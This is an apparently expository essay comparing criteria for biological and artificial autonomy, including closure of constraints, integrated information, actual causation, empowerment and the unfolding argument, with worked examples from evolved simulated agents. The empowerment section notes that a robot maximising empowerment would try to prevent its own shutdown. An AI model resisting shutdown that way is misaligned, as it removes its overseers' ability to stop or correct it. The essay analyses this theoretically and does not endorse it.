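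The criteria classify borderline cases differently. Suppose the robot finds its own charging point, detects worn joints and replaces them from a box of factory-made spares.

| Criterion | Candle flame | Virus | Self-repairing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopoiesis | No | No | No |
| Closure of constraints | No | Not alone; arguable inside a host | Only if it renews every part that its repairs depend on |
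| Semantic information | Very little | Depends on the time span and the choice of system | Yes |
| Markov blanket | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Adaptive active inference | No | No | Yes, if it plans ahead |
| Farnsworth's two conditions | Closure in a weak sense, no goal | Neither | A goal, but no closure |

A flame melts and vaporises its own fuel and draws in fresh air, so it helps to maintain the conditions it needs. But it uses up the wick instead of rebuilding it, and the rising air changes as fast as the burning does, so the air isn't a constraint on the burning. *Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) follows the theorist Mark Bickhard in contrasting the flame with a bacterium. Both maintain themselves, but only the bacterium can change how it does so when conditions change. As with the hurricanes, scrambling would have little effect on flames in similar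 rooms.

Outside a cell, a virus particle neither makes nor repairs its shell, and over a few hours it persists much as a rock does. Inside a host, the genome of an RNA virus can direct the production of an enzyme that copies the genome. The genome and the enzyme are constraints that literally meet the definition of closure, although the host supplies the ribosomes, energy and raw materials. An advocate of the definition could reply that the virus makes new copies and doesn't maintain the old one. Excluding viruses because they depend on a host would be riskier, since animals also depend on other organisms. Semantic information is close to zero for a virus particle over an hour, but could be high for a viral lineage over several weeks, because a virus that ends up in the wrong host species may leave no descendants.

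The robot does best on semantic information, the criterion on which the flame does worst. Its map of the charging point is as useful to it as the bird's memory of its food, and scrambling the map would leave the robot with a flat battery. But a factory made its joints, and if it can't replace its own processor, one essential constraint doesn't depend on anything in the robot. Horibe and Suzuki would also point out that its designers assigned its goals. Semantic information measures how a system uses information to persist, regardless of who built it. Autopoiesis and closure of constraints concern where the parts come from, so a robot could improve on semantic information without improving on these two criteria, or the reverse.

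### Combining the criteria and measuring closure

A recent proposal by Guénin--Carlut tries to combine these criteria by using two versions of the free energy principle. The original version describes how a system behaves while its constraints stay fixed, and a newer one, based on how systems observe each other, describes how the constraints themselves change. This would answer the complaint that free energy accounts assume the organism's structure without explaining it. Guénin--Carlut says the article doesn't provide the full mathematics for joining the two versions.

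Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, found that lower free energy correlated with higher integrated information in simulated agents, though weakly in some cases. They calculated both quantities for the agent's internal model of its world, so the correlation is not evidence about whether an agent makes its own parts.

Hinrichs and colleagues tried to measure closure directly. For a system to be autonomous, they require closure, a steady flow of usable energy, information that the system must use energy to keep, and moderate sensitivity to noise. Their main example is a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small grains. The grains repel one another, but a constant flow of ions creates attractions that can hold them together in spiral strings, and the strings channel the flow. When the flow stops, the strings dissolve,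 whereas a computer simulation of the plasma can be paused and resumed without loss. Hinrichs and colleagues regard this difference as decisive.

Their measurements did not support the theory. They compared a heat-driven convection pattern, which should lack closure, with a simulated chemical pattern that maintains itself and divides. They reduced each to one number, the variation across the pattern, and applied three measures:

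| Measure | Convection | Self-maintaining pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Information maintenance | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Closure (share predicted by the system's own past) | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Sensitivity to noise | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The self-maintaining pattern and the convection had almost the same closure scores, and the small difference between them was in the opposite direction to the one Hinrichs and colleagues had predicted. They attribute this to their choice of a single number, which reflects how active a pattern is rather than how it is organised. Counting the separate pieces in each pattern distinguished the two, with about 192 in the self-maintaining pattern and 64 in the convection, but they don't consider having many small pieces the same as closure.

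They therefore claim no measured difference in closure. They base their argument that plasmas have closure on a description of the mechanism, which in the laboratory runs on an external voltage. A better observable might not be enough, because their closure measure compares how well the system's past and the environment predict the system's future. They acknowledge that this measures predictive self-determination, not self-production. To test for self-production, an experimenter would have to remove a constraint, such as the enzyme in the simplified cell, and see whether the membrane that depends on it stops being rebuilt.

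## Actions caused from within

Suppose the two elements that copy each other belong to a larger network with a sensor and a motor. If the motor copies the sensor's state at every step, the pair still has its causal border, but nothing inside that border affects what the motor does. Similarly, a cell could rebuild its own membrane while the latest stimulus alone determined how it moved. So a border, even one the system makes itself, doesn't show that the system's actions come from inside it.

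Albantakis therefore defines an agent by two conditions. It must be an open system with stable causal borders that it defines and maintains itself, and it must be able to perform actions that causally originate within it. Searching for maxima of Φ can identify the borders, but it doesn't address how the system maintains them. The search also can't find the origin of an action, because Φ concerns what a system does to itself.

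### What caused the motor's state

An actual cause is what brought about a particular event, as opposed to what generally causes events of that type. It can be hard to find even when the whole system can be observed. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat human champions at the board game Go. An engineer could record every parameter of the program and every step of its calculation and still not know which part of the board position led to a given move.

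Their method uses the same cause probabilities as the search for borders, but only for the states that actually occurred. For a single motor in state y, the strength of an earlier state x as a cause is

α = log₂ [ p_cause(x | y) / p(x) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of x when all earlier states are equally likely, and p_cause(x | y) is its probability given the motor's state. The candidate x may be the state of one element or of several together. The candidate with the largest α is the actual cause. If a set of elements ties with one of its subsets, the analyst chooses the subset.

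Take a motor that comes on only if a sensor and a hidden unit were both on one step earlier. Suppose the sensor was on, the hidden unit was off, and the motor is therefore off. Three of the four possible input states leave the motor off, and the hidden unit is off in two of those three. Its probability of having been off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The sensor is on in only one of the three, so the probability that it was on falls, and it is not a cause. The two inputs together also score 0.415 bits, but the hidden unit alone is the smaller set. The other cases work in the same way:

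| Sensor | Hidden unit | Motor one step later | Actual cause | α in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | both together | 2 |
| on | off | off | hidden unit | 0.415 |
| off | on | off | sensor | 0.415 |
| off | off | off | one or the other, undetermined | 0.415 |

The motor stays off in three of these cases, and the cause is inside the device in one, outside it in another, and undetermined in the last. When both inputs are off, either alone would have kept the motor off, so the method can't determine whether the cause was internal. Albantakis and colleagues accept such results because they allow each event only one actual cause. Under other accounts, both inputs would be causes, just as lightning and a dropped match are both causes of a forest fire that either could have started.

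The answer also depends on what the analyst allows to vary. If she holds the hidden unit on as a fixed background condition, the motor copies the sensor, and the sensor becomes the only cause, with a strength of 1 bit. An analyst who treats an agent's memory as fixed in this way will find the causes of its actions outside the agent.

An action may involve several motors, and their joint state can have a cause of its own. To test for one, the analyst replaces p(x) in the formula with the probability of x after the least damaging cut, which lets each motor account for only its own part of the earlier state. Suppose two motors receive signals from the same two units. The first motor comes on if at least one unit is on, and the second only if both are. If exactly one unit was on, only the first motor comes on. This combination excludes two of the four possible earlier states, so the one that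 occurred has a probability of 1/2. If each motor accounts for only one unit, the probability is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. The joint state therefore adds log₂(9/8), or about 0.17 bits.

### Causes of causes

An actual cause is an event with its own earlier causes, so the analyst can search for those too. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) collect all the elements that contributed to the motors' states, look one step back for the causes of those elements' states, and repeat until only sensors remain or they reach a set limit.

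Suppose the motor that needs both inputs has a hidden unit that comes on one step after the sensor does and then stays on. The device now ignores the first flash of light and responds to any later one. If the sensor detects flashes only at steps 1 and 9, the motor comes on at step 10, and the cause is the joint state of the sensor and the hidden unit at step 9. The sensor's state has no cause in the network. The hidden unit was on at step 9 because it was on at step 8, and so on back to step 2, when it came on because of the flash at step 1. Part of the cause of the motor's movement therefore stayed inside the device for eight steps, but it originally came from outside, through the sensor.

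Juel and colleagues leave open whether a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final event. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the king's tea because he saw an assassin poison it. The poisoning caused the bodyguard to act, and the antidote caused the king to survive, but it would be strange to say that the poisoning caused the king to survive. So even if each event in a long chain caused the next, some of the early events may not be causes of the action.

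### Agents that catch falling blocks

Juel and colleagues applied the procedure to simulated agents that had evolved to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each agent is three units wide and moves left or right along the bottom of a small grid while one block at a time falls diagonally towards it. It has up to eight two-state elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units. A sensor comes on when a block is directly above it at any height, so the agent needs some memory to tell which way the block is moving. The researchers compared three conditions:

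- In the baseline condition, agents with two sensors had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3.
- In the one-sensor condition, agents had the same task but only the left sensor.
- In the hard-task condition, agents with two sensors had to catch sizes 1 and 4 and avoid sizes 2 and 3.

In each condition, 50 populations of 100 agents evolved for 30,000 generations. Agents reached a success rate of at least 80% in 49 baseline populations and 48 hard-task populations, but in only 11 one-sensor populations. The main comparison used those 11.

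In one recorded step, an agent moved right because its left motor was off and its right motor was on. One sensor and one hidden unit caused the left motor's state (1.415 bits). The same sensor and two other hidden units caused the right motor's state (0.415 bits) and also the joint state of the motors, which added another 0.415 bits. The other sensor was connected to both motors but caused neither state. When the agent moved right again 17 steps later, that sensor was among the causes.

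To separate internal from external contributions, the researchers divided each α equally among the elements of the cause. This gives the hidden units about 1.26 bits and the sensor about 0.98. The equal division is a convention, since half of a joint cause isn't itself a cause. An agent that combines one sensor with three hidden units gets a higher internal share than an agent that combines one with a single hidden unit, even if the sensor matters just as much in both.

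By this count, the one-sensor agents, which had to make up for the missing sensor with memory, had a larger share of internal direct causes of movement than the other two groups. The hard-task agents had about the same internal share as the baseline agents, but their causes included more elements, probably because the right movement depended more on context.

The researchers then followed the causes back for up to 15 steps. The chains lasted longer and were more complex in both difficult conditions than in the baseline. Hidden units and sensors both contributed more bits in these conditions, and the internal share was higher only in the one-sensor agents, not in those given the hard task. The measure of duration averages over an agent's elements and cannot exceed 15 steps, so it can rank the conditions but doesn't give the age of the oldest internal cause.

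The causal analysis provides information that a wiring diagram does not. Agents in the difficult conditions did have more connections among their hidden units, but the causal strengths differed between conditions even though the density of connections to the motors hardly did. The analysis can also give separate results for two occasions when the same agent makes the same movement, as in the example above.

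The study tests only the part of Albantakis's definition that concerns actions. Juel and colleagues counted all eight elements as the agent from the start and did not check whether those elements had a causal border. The sensors and motors would fall outside that border, as is usual in such agents.

### The regress to outside causes

One objection is that a system's internal causes have external causes themselves. In the device that waits for a second flash, the internal cause came from an earlier flash, and any memory has an outside cause if one goes back far enough. An agent's wiring also comes from outside, through evolution or a designer. If an action originates within a system only when nothing outside led to it, then no action in a deterministic world qualifies.

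Some philosophers avoid the regress by exempting agents from it. According to *The libertarian predicament*, the traditional theory of agent causation holds that an agent is not the kind of thing that can have a cause, although events involving the agent, such as its birth, can. A causal test could not identify such agents, because no pattern of causes and effects could show that something is of this kind.

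Randomness would also end the causal chain, but that would be little evidence of autonomy. If a hidden unit's state were set at random at every step, it would make no earlier state more probable, so it would have no actual cause. A movement that depended on that state would then count as starting inside the agent, which is the difficulty with noise that Farnsworth raised. Juel's study avoided this problem because its agents were deterministic.

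The better reply treats autonomy as a matter of how much internal causes contribute to an action and for how long. Juel and colleagues take this approach when they compare the share of causes that are internal and the lengths of causal chains. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) also argue that outside events can influence an organism's behaviour without determining it, because they act on activity that is already under way. They cite brain-imaging research in which a task changed activity in the relevant areas by only 1–2% of its background level. This suggests that most brain activity is not a response to the latest stimulus, but the background activity could still have little to do with a particular action.

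The standard also has to count how long the internal chain lasts and how much it carries. If the device's hidden unit had been on for a year, the chain would be very long but would carry only the fact that there was once a flash. A comparative standard therefore answers the regress only in part. It explains how the bacterium can be more autonomous than the doorbell, but not how large a system's contribution must be for the action to be its own.

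### The agent or its parts

Another challenge comes from an agent's own parts rather than its surroundings. Each of the agent's movements follows from events in its smallest parts, so it isn't clear what is left for the agent as a whole to cause.

In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) examined this with a simulated agent that did a harder version of the block task, catching blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoiding blocks of sizes 4 and 5. It succeeded in 97.7% of trials. At the larger scale, its network has two sensors, two motors and three hidden elements, A, B and C, each connected to the others. The researchers then built a smaller-scale version of the network from 72 simple logic gates. Groups of gates reproduce the behaviour of each hidden element and each motor, and 43 of the gates make up A, B and C. The gates update four times for every update of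 the larger-scale network.

In the state that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, the three elements had a higher Φ than the 43 gates, whose Φ was only 0.032. The weakest cut removes a connection between two gates inside B. Among the gates, this affects only those two, but among the three elements, it also changes how A and C constrain B. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the agent is more autonomous as three elements than as 43 gates. They could not search every smaller set of gates or every intermediate grouping, so another description might have a still higher Φ.

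They next looked for the cause of a movement to the left, which requires one motor on and the other off. Each motor's output comes from an AND gate. Both inputs together caused the on state with a strength of 2 bits, while a single input caused the off state with a strength of 0.415 bits. The two gates share no inputs, so their joint state had no further cause. Among the larger elements, however, one sensor together with A and C caused the joint state with a strength of 0.35 bits. The researchers therefore argue that only the larger scale explains why the two motor states occurred together.

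A reductionist could reply that the comparison is uneven. One step of the larger network takes four steps of the gates, so the researchers looked further back for a joint cause in the network than in the gates. The motors' gates do have common ancestors, which the researchers reached after tracing back a few steps. In that tracing, causal strength peaked every four steps, at the gates that carry each element's output to the others. An analysis of the gates over four steps at once might find a joint cause too. Albantakis and colleagues agree that the gates are enough to predict every movement, and they make a claim only about explanation.

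Even if the larger scale is the right one, the cause they found isn't the agent, because it leaves out B and includes a sensor, which lies outside the agent's causal border. An actual causation analysis generally identifies a few elements as the cause, whereas the claim that an organism causes its own actions is about the whole organism.

### Eight criteria for agent causation

Potter and Mitchell argue that whole organisms can cause their own actions. They propose eight criteria, each necessary and each a matter of degree, that together justify calling a system the cause of what it does.

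| Criterion | What the system needs |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary, and a condition out of equilibrium with its surroundings |
| Persistence | To last long enough to have effects, which organisms do by constantly renewing their organisation |
| Endogenous activity | Internal activity that outside events influence but do not determine |
| Holistic integration | Parts so dependent on one another that none accounts for the behaviour alone |
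| Low-level indeterminacy | Physical details that do not completely fix what happens next |
| Multiple realisability | Higher-level patterns that many different low-level states can produce |
| Historicity | A structure shaped by evolution and learning |
| Agent-level normativity | Events that are good or bad for the system as a whole |

The criterion of holistic integration is a reply to the view that one component can be credited with an action. In a bacterium, for example, a well-known chain of reactions leads from a food receptor to the flagellum, the tail it swims with. The cell's metabolic state also changes how this chain works, and researchers see a simple line of causes only because their experiments hold that state constant. This point resembles the one about background conditions. It shows that the chain isn't the whole cause, but not that every part of the bacterium is involved.

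Multiple realisability is meant to answer the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who asked why the physical base of a higher-level property couldn't cause everything attributed to that property. Suppose a neuron fires whenever it receives enough signals within a short time. It would still have fired if the timing had been slightly different, but not if there had been too few signals. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the higher-level pattern is the cause, because the effect depends on that pattern and not on the details.

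The reductionist can accept every fact in this example. On this view, "enough signals" is shorthand for a large set of physical states, and the neuron fired because its inputs were in one of them. The higher-level description is a convenient way to refer to that set, but it doesn't add a cause. The disagreement is about whether causing something means making a difference to it or physically producing it. Measures such as α are based on the difference-making view, so their results can't settle the disagreement.

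The criterion of indeterminacy is harder to defend. Potter and Mitchell argue that if the smallest parts fixed everything, higher-level causes would have nothing left to determine. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* endorses the eight criteria but recommends giving more weight to molecular randomness, from which an organism can select outcomes that suit its purposes. Yet Albantakis and colleagues found more integration at the larger scale in the 72 gates, which are completely deterministic. If such integration is enough for agent causation, then agent causation doesn't require indeterminacy.

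Historicity poses a different problem for causal tests. Potter and Mitchell hold that sugar means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors survived by swimming towards it. But a transition table describes only what the system does now. An identical network assembled at random would have the same Φ and the same actual causes, but no such history. Anyone who accepts this criterion therefore cannot tell whether a system is an agent from its present causes alone.

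### Influence over the world

Empowerment measures the outward direction, from a system's actions to what it can later perceive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, present it as a measure of how many options an agent has. Formally it is a channel capacity, the greatest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry to its later sensor state:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(later sensor state; action)

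The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities p(a) to the available actions. If each action always has the same outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can distinguish. Suppose an agent on a grid can sense its position and can move in four directions or stay put. Away from walls, its five actions lead to five positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was. That leaves three outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

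| Position | Outcomes after one action | Bits | Outcomes after two actions | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. If the agent could sense only which column it was in, it would distinguish three outcomes in the open and have 1.58 bits there too. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) has the analyst explicitly select which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

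An agent can use empowerment as a goal. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), one such agent calculates the empowerment of each neighbouring state and moves to the state with the most. On the grid, this would take it out of the corner. Salge and colleagues hypothesize that organisms without a more specific goal behave as if they were doing the same, because keeping one's options open is usually useful. They say that research has not yet established this.

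High empowerment does not show that an agent's actions come from inside it. Empowerment is calculated from the distribution of actions that would carry the most information, so how the agent actually chooses makes no difference. If a person steers the agent by remote control, its empowerment in the open is still 2.32 bits. For several actions in a row, the standard calculation also fixes the whole sequence in advance, which leaves out any ability to respond to events along the way. Conversely, a person who is awake but completely paralysed may think and make decisions, yet has no empowerment over the outside world.

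Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, see a closer connection between empowerment and autonomy. A switched-off robot has zero empowerment, even with a full battery, so a robot that tried to maintain its empowerment would try to prevent the shutdown. They argue that a system which keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to go on doing so, and that this amounts to organisational closure. The argument works only if the system maintains its own empowerment. A mechanic could keep a remote-controlled vehicle's empowerment above zero, though the vehicle would neither repair itself nor start its own movements.

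## Systems that behave alike but are built differently

A vehicle steered by remote control and a vehicle steered by its own program could make exactly the same movements along a road, yet most people would call only the second one autonomous. The vehicles still differ in behaviour, because a different radio signal would send the first off the road and have no effect on the second. The example therefore doesn't show that autonomy is separate from behaviour. The harder question is whether two systems could respond identically to every external input and still differ in autonomy.

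### Agents that follow a path

In her 2021 comparison, Albantakis approached this question by evolving agents that succeeded at the same task with different networks. An agent earned points for each location it visited along a winding path, where symbols indicated left or right turns. It had four or five sensors, three motors and at most four hidden units. She ran evolution 50 times under each of three conditions. In one condition, each symbol always meant the same direction. In the other two, the meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent benefited from finding out what a symbol meant and remembering it.

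| Condition | Generations | Runs ending in an agent that completed every path | Average hidden units in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, fixed meanings | 50,000 | 50 of 50 | 1.9 |
| Two symbols, changing meanings | 150,000 | 31 of 50 | 3.4 |
| Four symbols, changing meanings | 150,000 | 16 of 50 | 3.4 |

Albantakis compared the 97 agents that completed every path. They all passed a further test on two new paths.

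She calculated A from the agents' recorded activity, using four steps of sensor states in place of the environment's history. A was about 0 bits when the meanings were fixed and about 1 bit when they changed, and it hardly varied between agents in the same condition. Four symbols did not require more memory than two, because no agent in the four-symbol condition used both of the sensors that encoded them.

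The causal version of A was also higher in the memory conditions, but it varied widely within each condition. The correlation between the two versions was 0.70. Since the observational version hardly varied within a condition, most of that correlation must come from the difference between tasks. Albantakis concludes that the observational measure reflects what a task requires, while the causal measure also depends on how an agent meets those requirements.

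However, her causal version both replaces observation with intervention and weights all sensor states equally, as effective information does with system states. Two agents can therefore differ on this measure because of states that neither would enter while doing the task.

Under IIT 3.0, Φ was 0 for every agent without loops between different units. Such agents evolved in all three conditions. One of them completed every path with changing meanings, although its only loops ran from two hidden units back to themselves. A unit that feeds back to itself can store a bit, so this kind of memory doesn't require integration. The zeros depend on the version of the theory, because all 97 agents had at least one unit of this kind and, under IIT 4.0, even one such unit can have a border.

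The comparison also doesn't hold behaviour constant. The agents were all successful, but they used different strategies, and two in the four-symbol condition had no working connection to either symbol sensor. Differences in behaviour could therefore explain some of the variation in their causal scores. The study shows that networks that succeed at the same task can have different causal scores, which is a weaker result than showing that networks with identical behaviour can have different scores.

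### One criterion without another

The share of an action's direct causes that were internal also varied widely within each condition, and it did not correlate with any of the other measures. Albantakis picked out three networks to illustrate how the criteria can combine:

| Condition | Self-determination (causal A) | Integration (Φ) | Internal share of direct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, changing meanings | High | High | High |
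| Two symbols, fixed meanings | Low | 0 | High |
| Two symbols, fixed meanings | Intermediate | Intermediate | Low |

An agent's actions can start inside it even when it hardly determines its own states. In a simple relay, for example, a hidden unit copies the sensor and the motor copies the hidden unit. The hidden unit is the direct cause of every movement, so the internal share is 100%. But the sensor's last two states fully determine both units, so A is 0, and Φ is 0 because there are no loops.

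The opposite case is the network that contains a copying pair but has a motor that simply copies the sensor. With random starting states, the pair gives the network 2 bits of A and a causal border, but the internal share is 0.

Tracing causes further back, as Juel and colleagues did, would show that the relay only passes on what came from outside. But the criteria still wouldn't agree in general, because a system can determine its own states without using them to act. Informational closure did not clearly correlate with Φ either. None of these measures can therefore serve as a general score for autonomy, and different measures may rank the same agents differently.

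### Two agents and one apparent goal

Earlier, in *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis asked what such differences mean for an agent's goals. She used the block task with blocks of sizes 1 and 3. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced an agent that never failed. Six of those 13 agents had recurrent connections, so integration gave no clear advantage in this task. She compared a feed-forward agent with an integrated agent, both of which performed perfectly.

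An observer could say that either agent is trying to catch small blocks. That describes the agent's behaviour perfectly, but it just restates the rule the experimenter used to select agents. Albantakis argues that a goal is meaningful for the agent itself only if it is part of the agent's own causal structure.

Information in the agent's internal states about the blocks is a correlation between those states and categories the observer chose. The agent may not use it, so finding it isn't enough. There also has to be a system that the goal belongs to. Albantakis describes the feed-forward agent as a "cascade of switches" around which any border would be arbitrary.

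She does not attribute goals to the integrated agent either. Its two hidden elements form at most three mechanisms, which could specify little more than that something is probably one way and not another. She therefore treats integration as necessary for having goals and leaves open what else they require.

This is a good argument against inferring goals from behaviour alone, but the requirement of integration needs further support. A feed-forward network could contain a unit that responds only to small blocks and steers towards them. That unit would play a causal role, so the goal would not exist only in the observer's description. To deny that the goal belongs to the network, one must already accept IIT's claim that only an integrated set is a system in its own right. The experiment does not test that claim.

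### The argument for structure

The general argument that structure matters for autonomy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomy is self-determination by a system that is distinct from its environment.
2. Whether something is one distinct system, and how far it determines itself, depends on its internal mechanisms and how they are connected.
3. Systems with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms and connections.
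4. Therefore, systems with the same behaviour can differ in autonomy.

Everyone in the debate accepts the definition of autonomy and agrees that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They disagree about whether self-determination depends on the mechanisms themselves, and not just on the behaviour they produce.

Functionalists hold that a state's function matters, not what realises it. On the strictest version of this view, only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs matters. Two agents that remember what a turn symbol means would then be equally independent of their immediate surroundings, even if one stores the memory in a single unit and the other in a loop of four.

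### Unfolding a loop

In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues used this kind of equivalence to argue against IIT and other theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure. They start from the mathematical result that feed-forward networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as desired. Any recurrent network can therefore be "unfolded" into a feed-forward one that does the same thing.

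For example, a light can be added to the two elements that copy each other. B still copies A, but A takes the opposite of B's state whenever the light is on. Both elements are off at the start. With the light held fixed as part of the environment, A and B determine each other's next states, so they still have a causal border. At step 6, A is on if the light was on at exactly one or all three of steps 2, 4 and 6.

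A network without a loop can produce the same output. Four relay units can pass along a record of the light, each copying the one before it. An output unit then receives the light's state from the current step, two steps ago and four steps ago, and comes on if the light was on in an odd number of those steps. This unit matches A for six steps, whatever the light does, but the network is feed-forward and has a Φ of 0.

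The argument against structural theories of consciousness has four premises:

- Science relies on physical measurements, which in the study of consciousness are based on people's reports.
- For any recurrent system, there is a feed-forward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
- No experiment can tell two such systems apart by physical measurement unless it measures their brain activity or other internal workings.
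- Researchers can't assume in advance that a kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to find.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that a structural theory is false if it allows that the unfolded system can be conscious, and untestable by experiment if it rules this out. They imagine a surgeon replacing the recurrent sound-processing areas of a person's brain with a feed-forward implant that gives the same outputs. The person would describe the sound of rain exactly as before, so no report could support the claim that their experience had changed.

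They also show how to raise Φ without changing what a network does. Suppose a feed-forward network computes a function F in two stages, f₁ and then f₂. An engineer inserts a highly integrated device between the stages, which transforms the signal by some function g, and adds a feed-forward network that reverses the transformation:

f₂(g⁻¹(g(f₁(x)))) = f₂(f₁(x)) = F(x)

The output is unchanged, but the network now has the Φ of the inserted device, which can be as high as the engineer likes.

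### How far the equivalence goes

The network with four relays matches the looped pair for only six steps. At step 7, a flash from step 1 no longer affects the output unit but still affects A. Matching the pair for longer requires more relays, while the pair itself needs only two elements for a run of any length.

Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which Hanson and Walker (2020) point to in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, avoids this limit. It breaks a machine with a finite number of states into simpler machines arranged in a one-way cascade. The simpler machines can keep states of their own, so the cascade does not run out of memory. The cascade resembles the path-following agents whose only loops ran from a unit back to itself.

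Learning creates a more serious difficulty. In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues (2025) prove that the equivalence fails for recurrent networks whose connection strengths change rapidly. One of them, Schurger, also co-wrote the original argument. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, notes that these proofs don't show whether the equivalence fails because of the recurrence or the plasticity. They also don't rule out other substitutes, such as a lookup table that lists an output for every possible input. The caveat doesn't apply to Albantakis's agents, because their wiring stays fixed during their lives.

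Feed-forward networks are also usually much larger than recurrent networks that do the same thing. Doerig and colleagues accept this and suggest that brains are recurrent because they must fit inside a skull. Integration could then be a good marker of consciousness in humans without being consciousness itself. Albantakis also accepts that a feed-forward network could solve any task with enough elements and time. When she and her colleagues gave agents a harder block task, the agents evolved more integrated networks, which she attributes to the economy and flexibility of such networks. Because both sides expect evolution to favour integration, finding it in evolved systems can't settle the dispute.

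### Measuring the inside

Several replies reject the restriction to reports and outward behaviour. *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020) objects that the argument assumes functionalism from the start. According to a SelfAwarePatterns blog post, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), the reply also holds that it is fair to use what is known about a human's internal structure when comparing a human with a black box.

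In the example with the light, an internal intervention easily distinguishes the two networks. If an experimenter reverses B's state once, A is wrong at every second step from then on. In the other network, reversing a relay's state changes the output at most twice before the disturbance leaves the chain.

Doerig and colleagues answer part of this by treating stimulation of the brain as one more input, whose effects an unfolded network can also reproduce. An engineer who knew that the experimenter would disturb B could build a feed-forward network with an extra input that had the same effect on the output for a limited time. But this works only if the engineer has planned for the intervention and the experimenter looks only at the output. An experimenter who can set and read every unit can work out each network's transition table, and the tables differ.

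Some functionalists think a system's function should also depend on its internal workings. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, first defined a system's functional states by how it would respond to every possible sequence of future inputs. That definition makes a recurrent network, its unfolded version and a lookup table equivalent. They now consider it incomplete and propose adding how interventions inside the system affect its internal states. Under the revised definition, two systems can behave the same way but have different functions.

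*When philosophical nuance matters* makes the related point that IIT allows very different materials to realise the same abstract network. In that respect IIT is compatible with functionalism, and its critics describe function in less detail. This seems right, and the dispute is then about how much detail a description of function should include. The unfolding argument can't settle that, because it assumes that describing inputs and outputs is enough.

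Hoel argues that a purely behavioural theory of consciousness is unfalsifiable and therefore trivial. Its predictions can never conflict with the evidence, because both come from the same behaviour. A behavioural criterion of autonomy would similarly add nothing to a description of what a system does. That is acceptable for operational autonomy, but such a criterion would explain self-determination poorly.

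### From consciousness to autonomy

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) write in a later response to critics, *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, that IIT "may be a good theory of something, but not of consciousness". It could be a good theory of autonomy.

The unfolding argument depends on researchers having to infer consciousness from reports and behaviour. But if causal autonomy means having elements that constrain one another as a whole, researchers can test for it directly by intervening on those elements. A clockwork clock and an electronic one may always show the same time, but anyone who opens them can see which has a spring. An unfolded network would lack integration, and its behaviour would not be evidence to the contrary.

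However, this reply links integration to autonomy by definition. An experiment can show that a network is integrated, but not that autonomy consists in integration. Someone who wants to show that integration matters will probably point to something it helps a system do, such as recover from disturbances, and a non-integrated system might do that too. The yeast backbone can't settle the question, because it recovers from fewer disturbances than the full network and so doesn't behave the same way.

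Inserting an integrated device poses a greater problem for using Φ as a measure of autonomy. The device could give a robot with a feed-forward controller a causal border and a very high Φ without changing any of its movements, yet it would be strange to call the robot more autonomous. Requiring actions to originate within the border might not exclude the robot, because every signal passes through the device on its way to the motors. Excluding it would require examining what the device contributes to the action, and here the network that follows the device cancels its contribution.

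Closure of constraints is much less vulnerable to these arguments. In the simplified cell, unfolding the loop between membrane and enzyme would mean supplying a new enzyme for each round of repairs instead of having the cell make it. Like the robot with a box of factory-made spares, the resulting system could maintain itself as the cell does for a while, but it would fail when the spares ran out. A loop of production therefore affects what a system can do, and an observer who waits long enough can see the difference.

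## Agents as systems that adapt to the effects of their actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is the rule by which a system's actions depend on what it observes. The definition is built on tests that change what an action achieves. For example, an observer who sees a robot replace its worn joints may think that it is trying to keep itself running. One way to test this is to give the robot joints that work just as well when worn and see whether it still replaces them.

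Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plug would, but it would still be the same size if the pipe were wider. In a later forum post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green. If the grass didn't need water, he probably wouldn't water it. The rock and Mr Jones both affect the world, but only Mr Jones acts as he does because of the effect. Watching him water the lawn every evening wouldn't show this, since he might do it out of habit.

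### Rules as variables

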